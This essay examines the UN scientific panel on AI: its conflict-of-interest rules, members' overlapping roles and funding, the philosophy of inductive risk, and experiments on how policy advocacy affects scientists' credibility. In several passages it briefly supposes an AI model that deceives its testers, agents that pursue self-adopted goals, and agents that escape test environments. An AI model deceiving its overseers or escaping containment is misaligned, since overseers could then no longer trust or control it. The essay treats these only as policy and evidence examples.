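The UN Panel spreads power more widely, since no one person both chose its 40 members and controls the wording. So more depends on how the UN chose the members and what it learned about their interests.

The disclosure rule changed while governments were negotiating the Panel. A June 2025 draft resolution (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. By mid-July, another draft (United Nations, 2025) required full disclosure of "all conflicts of interest" but dropped the three adjectives, which left candidates somewhat more room to decide for themselves what counted as a conflict.

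More than 2,600 people applied. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO had independently reviewed the candidates. In *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), Peter Kahl, who writes the newsletter *Governing Silence*, says the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed remedies that included recusal. He considers this a good model.

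At the Panel's first meeting, Guterres told members that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", the United Nations reported. As a UN expert, each member has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

The public has to take most of this on trust. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says that members must disclose financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. It doesn't say that anyone outside the UN can read the disclosures, and it doesn't mention recusal. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the members were appointed, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Published disclosures would have let other governments judge whether the concern was fair.

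Interests also change after an appointment. LawZero's award from Canada and Germany came about seven months after Bengio joined the Panel, so no check made beforehand could have covered it. The European Union (2025) requires experts on the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act to update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, and its AI Office can dismiss those who don't meet their obligations. Kahl writes that Bengio also sits on this panel.

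A stricter way to handle interests is to keep people who have them off the panel. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that the UN exclude from its main expert committee anyone who works for a company or government or earns significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could join. Companies would give their views through an advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties.

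That rule would have kept Barral and the Panel's other company employees off the main committee. It would probably not have excluded Bengio, because it covers jobs and fees, not campaigning. Morse and colleagues would instead handle opinions by making it normal for the report to include "all credible positions on an issue". The UN chose to admit company employees and rely on disclosure. This gives the Panel these employees' knowledge of the most advanced systems, but makes the quality of the disclosure much more important.

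### What the critics want published

In July 2026, a week after the Panel presented its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that it had asserted its independence without demonstrating it, leaving readers no means of checking. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that they did not doubt the integrity of prominent members and had no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel.

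They compared three ways of handling declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC has a standing committee review individual disclosures in confidence. Because the Panel itself warns about the concentration of power in AI, Tucker and colleagues want it to follow the medicines agency. They made five proposals:

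- The Panel should publish its method, including how it weighs evidence, sets priorities and decides when members disagree.
- It should publish summaries of its meetings, records of its deliberations, the evidence it receives and its responses to experts' comments.
- It should present competing scientific views where there is no consensus, and say how strong the evidence is for each.
- All members should publish their interests, and the UN should disclose the amount and conditions of every donation. A standing committee should manage conflicts, with rules on recusal and attention to balance among authors.
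- Donors should pay into a common pool so that no government's money maps onto a particular output, and a firewall should separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

The third proposal matters most for the dual role. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. A reader can't tell from this whether all 40 members supported the warnings about loss of control or only 25 did. Ressa told reporters that the report kept only the minimum everyone agreed on, but she is a co-chair. If Bengio's colleagues did restrain him, a published record of the disagreements would be the best evidence, so people who defend him by pointing to the process have the most reason to want one.

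Full records could also do harm. A member might argue less freely if her government had strong views on AI and could read what she said. The Panel could avoid this by publishing minority opinions and the reasons for them without names, though this would make it harder to connect an opinion with its author's interests.

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the Panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. Governments cannot, because the Panel controls its own text. According to the preliminary report, United Nations University employs the drafting staff, but even they answer to the Panel on content. In a paper on scientific panels, United Nations University (2025) had advised that such panels should draw on the private sector's knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest.

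Outside review is less developed. The Panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, and described the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts. Limited outside review is understandable for a first report on a tight schedule, but review works best before publication. In the earlier worked example, review made a committed chair's warnings nearly as informative as a neutral chair's.

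The article by Tucker and colleagues ends with two disclosures. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, the website that published the article, had received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors. The disclosures take only a few lines and let readers allow for possible bias. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their complaints in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

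### Who writes the rules

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which Tony Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the Panel with two older bodies, the IPCC and the biodiversity body IPBES. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that in both older bodies governments help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. An assessment takes the IPCC six or seven years and IPBES about three, which leaves time for extensive review. The UN Panel has only a year, and its thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports.

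In both older bodies, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules of procedure, including the conflict-of-interest policy, and a smaller bureau administers them. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI Panel, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution and left the rest open. He writes that the Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore both write the rules and apply them.

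On that reading, Bengio helps to write and then administer the rules that will apply to his own post at LawZero. This weakens the institutional defence even if he behaves perfectly, because under that defence the public was not supposed to have to judge his character. Tucker and colleagues, by contrast, say that managing interests and funding is up to the member states and the UN Secretariat, and that only their first three proposals are within the Panel's remit. An outside committee appointed by the General Assembly would fit their view better and would also protect Bengio from the charge of judging his own case.

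Copying the IPCC completely would bring other problems. Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval by governments the most serious threat to the IPCC's independence. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Oweke says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A process can carefully balance governments' interests and still produce a text that understates the evidence. But governments could set the Panel's rules on conflicts of interest without having any say over its findings.

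Oweke also reports that governments quarrelled over how independent the Panel should be of them, but widely agreed that it must be independent of big technology companies. He doubts that they achieved this, since four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. These four might privately favour strict licensing, but they would still need to declare their financial ties.

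### The Panel's donors

The Panel also depends on outside support. In its preliminary report, it thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without whom it "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate cash from help in kind. Germany supports both the Panel and LawZero, which one of the Panel's co-chairs leads. This is no evidence that Germany influenced the brief on loss of control, and a government may have good reasons to fund both, but readers should be able to find the connection in a register without having to piece it together.

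Four days after the brief appeared, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation in the British news outlet Byline Times. His article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. If so, those donors could gain or lose from what the Panel says about the companies, although their investments don't give the Panel's scientists a stake of their own.

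The headline also says that the UN acknowledged conflicts, which goes further than the UN's own published words. The preliminary report acknowledges that the Panel needed its donors, and the *FAQ* explains that members must disclose interests that could create a conflict. Neither concedes that a conflict exists. The headline quotes only the word "conflicts", which could come from an admission or from an official describing the rules, so it is weak evidence that the UN admitted anything. The question about donors is still reasonable, and publishing the amounts and conditions of the donations would largely answer it.

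### Bengio's overlapping British roles

Writing about Bengio's work for Britain, Kahl argues that one person's roles in several institutions can escape notice even when each institution applies its own checks. The sums and official answers that follow are as he reports them.

In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without inviting other bids. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". The Safety Report needed researchers and writers who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials first assessed conflicts of interest, as the law on public contracts required. When asked in the House of Lords whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that the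 assessment existed.

In July 2025 Bengio joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute for research on keeping AI under human control. The board's members "guide the direction and research focus" of the work. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from government, industry and charitable partners and was supporting 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero.

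In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what part the board plays in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, who had stepped aside in the first round and how much LawZero had received. The government replied that LawZero had a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not address declarations or recusal.

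The minister's statement answers the most damaging suspicion, that Bengio helped to award his own organisation a grant. It leaves open whether he influenced what kind of research the fund would support, which an adviser could do in a way that favours his own laboratory without seeing an application. The government published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so Bengio could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted him beforehand. Kahl could not establish whether they had. He presents these as questions for the institution, not as allegations against Bengio. The government had openly named LawZero as Bengio's organisation when it announced the project.

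The Mila contract paid for work on the Safety Report, so it followed from Bengio's appointment as chair. It could look like favouritism, but it didn't obviously give him a reason to reach one conclusion over another. The LawZero grant is more closely connected to the findings, because a report that takes loss of control seriously supports the case for funding research to prevent it. Even so, the two British payments together come to less than 1% of what Canada and Germany awarded LawZero that September. If money could sway Bengio's judgement, those larger awards would be the greater concern.

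Neither payment depends on his campaign for licences, and even if every contract and grant were published, readers could not tell from them whether his opinions had affected the report's tone.

Kahl attributes the gap to officials examining one decision at a time. Those awarding a contract look at the contract, and those awarding grants at the applications. Each can follow the rules without anyone considering how the roles affect one another. More speculatively, he suggests that institutions may have relied on earlier appointments, as Britain did when it appointed Bengio and listed his membership of a UN advisory board among his credentials. If so, each could have assumed that another had already asked the difficult questions.

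He asks each institution that appoints an expert to consider the expert's other roles as far as they bear on that job. The UN, for example, would decide whether the co-president of LawZero should help edit a brief on loss of control, regardless of what Britain had already asked him about his grants. He doesn't want a world supervisor of experts, and no British department could audit an appointment made by Canada or the UN.

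## The case that no assessment is neutral

Even if no member of the UN Panel had a grant, a company job or a campaign to declare, the members would still have to decide how strong the evidence for a claim must be before they print it. Some philosophers of science argue that nobody can decide this without judging how bad it would be to be wrong. If they are right, arbiters and brokers make value judgements too, and Pielke's line between them and advocates is much harder to draw.

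### Why evidence needs a threshold

The argument rests on inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began from the fact that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so there is always a gap between the evidence and the theory, as the philosopher Heather Douglas wrote in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* (2009), the opening chapter of her book on the subject. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

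Rudner thought the usual arguments against neutral science were too weak. These were that scientists have prejudices and that they choose which problems to study. Defenders of neutrality could grant both points and reply that a perfect scientist would put her prejudices aside, and that choosing a problem comes before the science starts. But even a perfect scientist would have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. Rudner was describing what sound reasoning requires, and left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out whether scientists actually weigh the consequences of error.

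### Two careful authors

Imagine that two authors of an assessment have to decide whether to write that a certain AI model "deceives its testers". They have read the same studies, and both think there is a 60% chance that the claim is true. (The numbers here are invented.)

If they leave the claim out and it is true, regulators will trust tests that the model can fool. Call the cost of that mistake M, for a missed danger. If they print the claim and it is false, a government may hold back a useful model for no reason. Call that cost F, for a false alarm. With p as the probability that the claim is true, an author should print it when the expected cost of leaving it out is greater:

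p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

The first author thinks a missed danger would be four times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, so she wants to print the claim. The second thinks a false alarm would be three times as bad, perhaps because he expects a frightened government to ban valuable research. His threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, so he wants to leave it out. Neither has misread the evidence, and neither needs to favour a particular law. But a reader can't tell from the report alone which threshold its authors used.

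### Rat livers and test transcripts

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that the same problem comes up well before the conclusion, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study.

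Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review settled their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards.

A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer protects the public but may impose needless costs on industry, and one who counts none does the reverse. Douglas thinks pathologists ought to consider which error would be worse, since they can foresee both. Researchers often avoid the problem by not telling pathologists which animals received the chemical, but in this case the pathologists could tell because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

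Researchers who read transcripts of AI tests face borderline cases too. Suppose that in 200 runs they find 12 clear lies and 18 answers that leave out an awkward fact. The model deceives its testers in 6% of runs if only the lies count, and in 15% if the omissions also count. A researcher who writes "deceives" is also accusing the model, not only describing it. One author might use the word for any output that misleads testers, while another might want evidence that the model was trying to mislead them.

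The number of runs also matters. If a model deceives its testers in 1% of runs on average, a test of 50 runs has about a 60% chance of catching nothing (0.99 to the 50th power is about 0.6). A tester who stops there risks missing something that would happen about 10,000 times in a million uses. Douglas makes the same point about the rat study, which had 50 animals at each dose and so could not detect a 1% rise in cancer.

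Some philosophers reply that scientists should let the people who use their findings weigh the consequences. Douglas answers that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that officials never see the choices scientists made in reading the slides. Such choices are especially hard to see in official assessments, where a minister may read a summary of a chapter that summarises a hundred papers.

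In Douglas's account, values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they can never count as evidence. A pathologist who sees a tumour because she wants to see one has made a mistake, whatever her reasons.

### Can hedging keep values out?

The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can avoid the problem by claiming less. The two authors could report a 60% probability, or give both the 6% and the 15% and explain how they counted, rather than choose between printing the claim and dropping it. If they knew too little even for that, they could say so. Betz argues that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns", and then leave politicians to decide how much risk to take. His model is the IPCC's guidance, under which authors match the kind of statement they make to how much they know.

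This works well for the two authors, who disagreed about whether to print the claim but agreed on the 60%. Both could sign a sentence that gave the figure, and each minister could apply her own threshold to it.

Rudner had already considered a similar reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 60% has to accept the claim that it is 60%, and she could be wrong about that too. Betz could tell her to hedge again and give a range, say 30% to 80%. But each hedge makes the sentence less useful. "The model may or may not deceive its testers" is as safe as "coal burns", but it helps nobody. She has to stop hedging somewhere, and deciding where means weighing the harm of being wrong against the harm of being useless.

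Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics rightly found fault with Rudner's argument, but concludes that science advisers must still make value judgements for practical reasons. One reason is that they have to report their views in a set form. An adviser who must choose between "medium" and "high" confidence, for example, has to round up or down if her real view lies between them.

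Hedged sentences can also favour one side. "Testers cannot rule out that the model deceives them" and "testers have not shown that the model deceives them" could both be true of the same studies, but they would lead to very different headlines. Betz's advice is still good because it leaves readers with fewer judgements to take on trust, but it doesn't show that an assessment can avoid them entirely.

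### Where science stops and politics starts

While philosophers of inductive risk look for values inside a piece of research, Jasanoff is more interested in who decides which questions belong to science. In her American Scientist review, she says that scholars in her field have never claimed that science should not constrain policy. They object when scientists take for granted the values built into their own work, because the public then never gets to debate priorities and methods that should be open to it. On this view, a broker could set out every option fairly and still mislead people if nobody had questioned how the broker defined the problem.

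Her point that this boundary shifts as people learn more applies to race as well as to carbon emissions. Biologists now say that skin colour is not associated with significant differences in ability, so discrimination is no longer a matter of values alone. The example also shows why experts shouldn't draw the boundary by themselves, since earlier biologists used their authority to defend racial discrimination.

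She also disputes Pielke's complaint that climate scientists wrongly narrowed the debate by embracing the Kyoto Protocol. In her view the treaty kept countries talking, so supporting it could mean supporting further negotiation. Whether a proposal narrows the choices therefore depends on what would happen without it. Supporters of a pause in AI development could argue that it preserves choices that a disaster would eliminate, while their opponents would say that a pause narrows the choices more than any other option.

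Jasanoff sees "enormous virtue" in committees that examine the facts dispassionately, as long as their membership is balanced and representative, and she does not conclude that all experts are partisans. She would judge an AI assessment by whether people with different concerns had a real say in choosing its questions.

### What the UN Panel emphasised

Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who asked the UN Panel to publish its methods, think its preliminary report fails a test of this kind. They complain that it focuses on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives much less attention to the inequalities and widespread harms that existing systems cause. They write that this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Because the Panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether the order reflects a considered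 judgement or who was on the Panel.

Even people who want science to be free of values usually accept that values guide the choice of what to study. Laboratory scientists make that choice before the research begins, but in an assessment it is a large part of the product, because a minister who reads only the summary mostly learns what the experts think deserves attention.

The resemblance is weak evidence of bias, though. Experts study what they think is important, so the Panel's report could resemble Bengio's research because he pushed for it, or because the reasons that persuaded him also persuaded his colleagues. If the Panel had put inequality first, its report would have resembled the work of other researchers. Either way, readers need the explanation that Tucker and colleagues ask for.

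They also criticise the evidence the Panel accepted. The Panel warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, including benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling. This is a case of inductive risk, since the Panel may exaggerate what AI can do if it trusts such evidence and may have little to say about the newest systems if it doesn't. It could have told readers which of these mistakes it was more anxious to avoid.

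### A definition without designers

Even defining AI involves a choice about what to emphasise. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the Panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote that AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union restored "designed to operate" in its AI Act the next year. The UN Panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and its definition mentions neither objectives nor designers.

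Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who build AI, and that governments may copy the omission into their policies. He attributes the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, because people who think of AI as acting by itself are less likely to ask who made it act that way.

Salvaggio is right that the definition leaves people out, but his explanation is less convincing. The OECD removed "human-defined" more than two years before the Panel existed. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the Panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. And Bengio did not hide companies' responsibility when he told the Security Council that the AI race resulted from their own choices.

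The older wording isn't neutral either. "Human-defined objectives" implies that people set an AI system's goals, but the Panel concluded in September that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A fuller definition would mention that people design and train these systems, but that they may still pursue goals nobody chose.

### Acting early or waiting

The Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and good evidence arrives slowly, so they can either act early on weak evidence or wait for stronger evidence. Each choice risks a different mistake, so a minister has the same problem as the two authors. Whether the framing is fair depends on how the report describes the two mistakes, and that description has changed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advises on regulating advanced AI, quotes the 2025 wording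 at length, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a newer version.

| Edition | If governments act early | If governments wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary" | Society might be unprepared, or mitigation might even be impossible |
| 2026 | Policies might be "ineffective or even harmful" | Society might be vulnerable to various risks |

In the 2025 edition, which the UK government published, the worst result of acting early is wasted effort, and the worst result of waiting is a danger that nobody can stop. Putting those outcomes into the authors' formula gives a very low threshold for action, so the wording leans towards precaution, although the report did not recommend it. The same edition's chapter on loss of control is more balanced. It says policymakers should consider what preparation would cost and that the risk may never materialise.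 The 2026 wording is fairer because it includes the harm that acting early can do.

Both versions still offer only two courses of action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) suggests a third, which is to make producing better evidence the first aim of regulation. It lists 15 goals for rules that would do this. It also warns that calls for more evidence can be a way to delay action, as they were over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Asking governments to wait is therefore no more neutral than asking them to act.

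People can accept both halves of the dilemma and still take a side. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) grants that early precautions are more likely to backfire, but rules out waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. A sceptic might object that the word "dilemma" makes waiting look like a decision that needs defending. People often expect whoever wants a new regulation to justify it, but they expect the manufacturer of a new medicine to show that it is safe. The Safety Report's framing doesn't settle which of these cases AI resembles, so readers will probably choose the one that suits the view they already hold.

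### Mapping the alternatives

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, accept that facts and values are entangled, and ask how an assessment can still avoid telling governments what to do. They propose that it describe several policies, each with its goals, underlying values and likely consequences. Scientists would set out these options, and politicians would choose among them after a public debate. Once a government has tried a policy, a later assessment would examine its actual consequences.

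The map has to include goals because people can change their minds about a goal when they learn about the means of reaching it. In the paper's example, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, so it burns a lot of fuel made from crops. Growing the crops takes land, which may raise food prices and even increase emissions. The government may then want to add food security to its goals, or reconsider the 2°C target. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say their method goes further than Pielke's honest broker because it examines consequences this widely and allows goals to be reconsidered in light of them.

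They report that the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions already does some of this. Its 2014 report explored the implications of different climate targets without recommending one. Edenhofer co-chaired that group, so he was partly judging his own work.

Neither of the AI assessments has drawn such a map. Part of one might look like this:

| Policy | What its supporters care about most | What might make them reconsider |
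|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | Preventing rare disasters, even if useful products arrive later | Only the largest companies can afford a licence |
| Stronger defences against misuse, with few limits on models | Keeping access to AI open and power spread out | Attackers improve faster than the defences |
| A pause on more capable models | Avoiding a mistake that nobody could reverse | Less careful developers elsewhere take the lead |
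| No new rules | Early benefits and the freedom to build | People who never agreed to the risk suffer serious harm |

A map like this would make a campaigning chair less of a worry, since her favourite policy would be one of several and her colleagues could fill in its drawbacks. But she would still have some influence over which policies were included. Edenhofer and Kowarsch recognise this danger and quote Schattschneider, the political scientist whose ideas underlie half of Pielke's grid, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other interested groups to help choose the policies, and they want the selection to cover opposing political views.

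The work would also be enormous. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that researchers poorly understand the effects of even existing climate policies, and that many governments would rather not have their policies examined. AI laws are newer, and the UN Panel has only a year for each report. The Panel could start with a thematic brief comparing policies on a single problem, such as AI agents that escape their test environments.

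### What survives of the distinction

The two authors disagreed because the evidence was middling. Both would print the claim that the model deceives its testers if its probability were 95%, and neither would if it were 10%. Their values decide the matter only between their thresholds of 20% and 75%. To reject the claim at 95%, an author would have to think a false alarm more than 19 times as bad as a missed danger, and few people would. Inductive risk therefore doesn't justify treating a well-supported finding as just another opinion. It matters most where the evidence is mixed, as it is on whether people will lose control of advanced AI.

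A proposal for licences is different, because the two authors could both be certain that the model deceives its testers and still disagree about how much delay or expense is acceptable. The line between assessment and advocacy is blurred, but a report on what AI agents did in July is much less partisan than a speech asking governments to license them.

Dressel's *Inductive risk* states the ideal of value-free science modestly, as a duty to avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible" in scientific choices. Rudner thought such judgements unavoidable and wanted scientists to be precise about the ones they made. Scientists writing an AI assessment could satisfy both views by hedging where it helps and, where it doesn't, saying which mistake they were more anxious to avoid.

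*Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that policymakers assume everyone has an interest and are untroubled by it, so it matters little to them whether scientists see themselves as brokers or advocates. If this is right, governments that want to regulate AI will use the Panel's findings and governments that don't will ignore them, whether or not Bengio campaigns.

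## Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

The claim that advocacy reduces trust in scientists is about policymakers, who are hard to recruit for experiments, so researchers have mostly studied ordinary citizens. They randomly assign people to see a scientist calling for a policy or the same scientist without the call, then compare how credible each group finds the scientist. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the call itself. The scientist who calls for a policy is often rated no less credible, contrary to what people who want assessors to stay out of campaigns expect. The largest losses of credibility come when scientists or their journals side with a political party.

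### Dr Wilson's Facebook posts

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia showed American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change. The team published the experiment in 2017, and one of Kotcher's co-authors described it in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. According to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*, 1,235 people took part, and the biography described Wilson as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist of a local television station.

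The post came in six versions. In one, Wilson reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, asked for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations, or asked for more nuclear power stations.

Participants found Wilson as credible when he called for action as when he reported evidence. His credibility did not noticeably fall when he asked for cuts at coal plants. Only his call for nuclear power lowered it, and only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Kotcher's team thought this might mean that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself.

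In Pielke's terms, Wilson was close to an honest broker when he discussed several policies and an issue advocate when he asked for cuts at coal plants, yet the audience trusted him about equally in both roles. The experiment could have missed a small difference, though. If the six groups were equal, each had about 206 people. Comparing two groups of that size would miss a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations nearly half the time. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings usually vary, and 0.2 of one is a small effect.)

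Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything. A climate scientist who gave up campaigning to regain conservatives' trust might therefore not succeed.

Participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment did not test a scientist who sounded partisan. They also saw Wilson promote his interview but did not see the interview itself. Donner, who proposed the continuum from science to advocacy, welcomed the findings but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they like, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

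### Mild and controversial proposals

The nuclear result raised the possibility that scientists lose trust when they back something controversial. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this on 2,453 American adults in the autumn of 2015. Dr Wilson appeared again, this time as the writer of a *USA Today* article about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some participants read only about the dangers, while others also read a mild proposal or a controversial one.

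For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot. For severe weather, Wilson asked for either better alerts or limits on building along the coast.

Participants then rated him on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and care for society, on an eight-point scale. The table shows how his average rating changed when he added a proposal to his account of the dangers. Its figures include the corrections that Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) made to errors in their data in *Correction*. These corrections did not affect their conclusions.

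| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 |

The loss from compulsory flu shots, both gains for severe weather and the gain from the mild climate proposal are unlikely to be due to chance. The other changes are too uncertain to rely on. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the flu proposal lowered Wilson's average rating by roughly 0.27 standard deviations, a noticeable but not ruinous drop.

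Wilson gained credibility by asking for limits on coastal building, so controversy can't be the whole explanation. Beall and colleagues suggest that people took compulsory flu shots more personally, since everyone would have to have one but few people own land by the sea. If they are right, an AI scientist might lose little public trust by asking for compulsory insurance for developers, which hardly anyone would have to buy. The scientist might lose more by asking for the withdrawal of a chatbot that millions of people use every day. But the experiment had only one controversial proposal for each topic, so this is a guess.

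Participants also said why they thought Wilson had written the article. Those who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible, and those who suspected he was promoting himself found him less credible. Those who thought he wanted to persuade people did not find him less credible on any topic. This suggests that the public might mind Bengio's stake in LawZero more than his speeches about licences. The evidence on motives is weaker than the rest because the researchers could not assign motives at random. People who already trusted Wilson may have thought better of his reasons.

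### Seeming credible and seeming impartial

Impartiality is not among the nine qualities, although it is probably the one governments most want in the chair of an assessment. A scientist can seem expert, honest and caring and still seem to take a side.

Beall and colleagues separately asked readers whether they agreed that Wilson wanted to provide impartial information. On a seven-point scale, agreement was 0.68 points lower when he asked for compulsory flu shots and 0.43 points lower when he asked for restrictions on medical marijuana. The marijuana proposal had no clear effect on his credibility, so its readers seem to have doubted his impartiality without thinking him less honest or less expert.

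A Dutch experiment tested two of Pielke's roles, using his terms for them. In January 2025, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues had 996 adults read an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants (*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, 2026). As a science arbiter, he explained the effects on the local climate. As an issue advocate, he also gave his opinions, told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own.

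The researchers had expected no difference, but readers rated the advocate slightly higher. The sample size and significance test imply a gain of about 0.18 standard deviations. He did best on qualities of goodwill, especially sensitivity. Readers were also more likely to think that his article mostly gave his own opinion.

Garden tiles are a fairly uncontroversial subject, and the advocate's article was more personal as well as more opinionated, so readers may have responded to his story of digging up his own garden rather than to his advocacy. Even on this subject, there was a small sign of polarisation. The more concerned readers were about climate change, the better the advocate did compared with the arbiter, and the least concerned tended to prefer the arbiter.

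Van Sebille and colleagues also summarise a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues in Germany and the United States. It found that advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to be acting in society's interest. An ordinary researcher might accept seeming less objective in return for goodwill. The loss matters more for the chair of an assessment, because governments can easily find other well-meaning experts and appointed her to give an account that all sides could accept.

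More drastic activism did not measurably reduce a scientist's credibility in one study of students. *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?* (Reynolds, 2024) describes how the psychologist Ronald Friedman gave 303 undergraduates in New York an article about heat waves, supposedly by an environmental scientist. Some then learned that the scientist had been arrested for civil disobedience against fossil fuel companies. They found his results as credible as other students did, and worried more about the danger he described than students who read only that he urged action. Most of the students were left-leaning or moderate, so they were a sympathetic audience.

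A review of research on climate scientists, led by Samuel Finnerty, found no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens or weakens their credibility or public trust, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. It was a narrative review, which compares studies in words and does not combine their results into a single estimate. Such an estimate would be hard to interpret anyway when the proposals range from garden plants to compulsory vaccination.

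### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president over Donald Trump. The following summer, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and had the other half read about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

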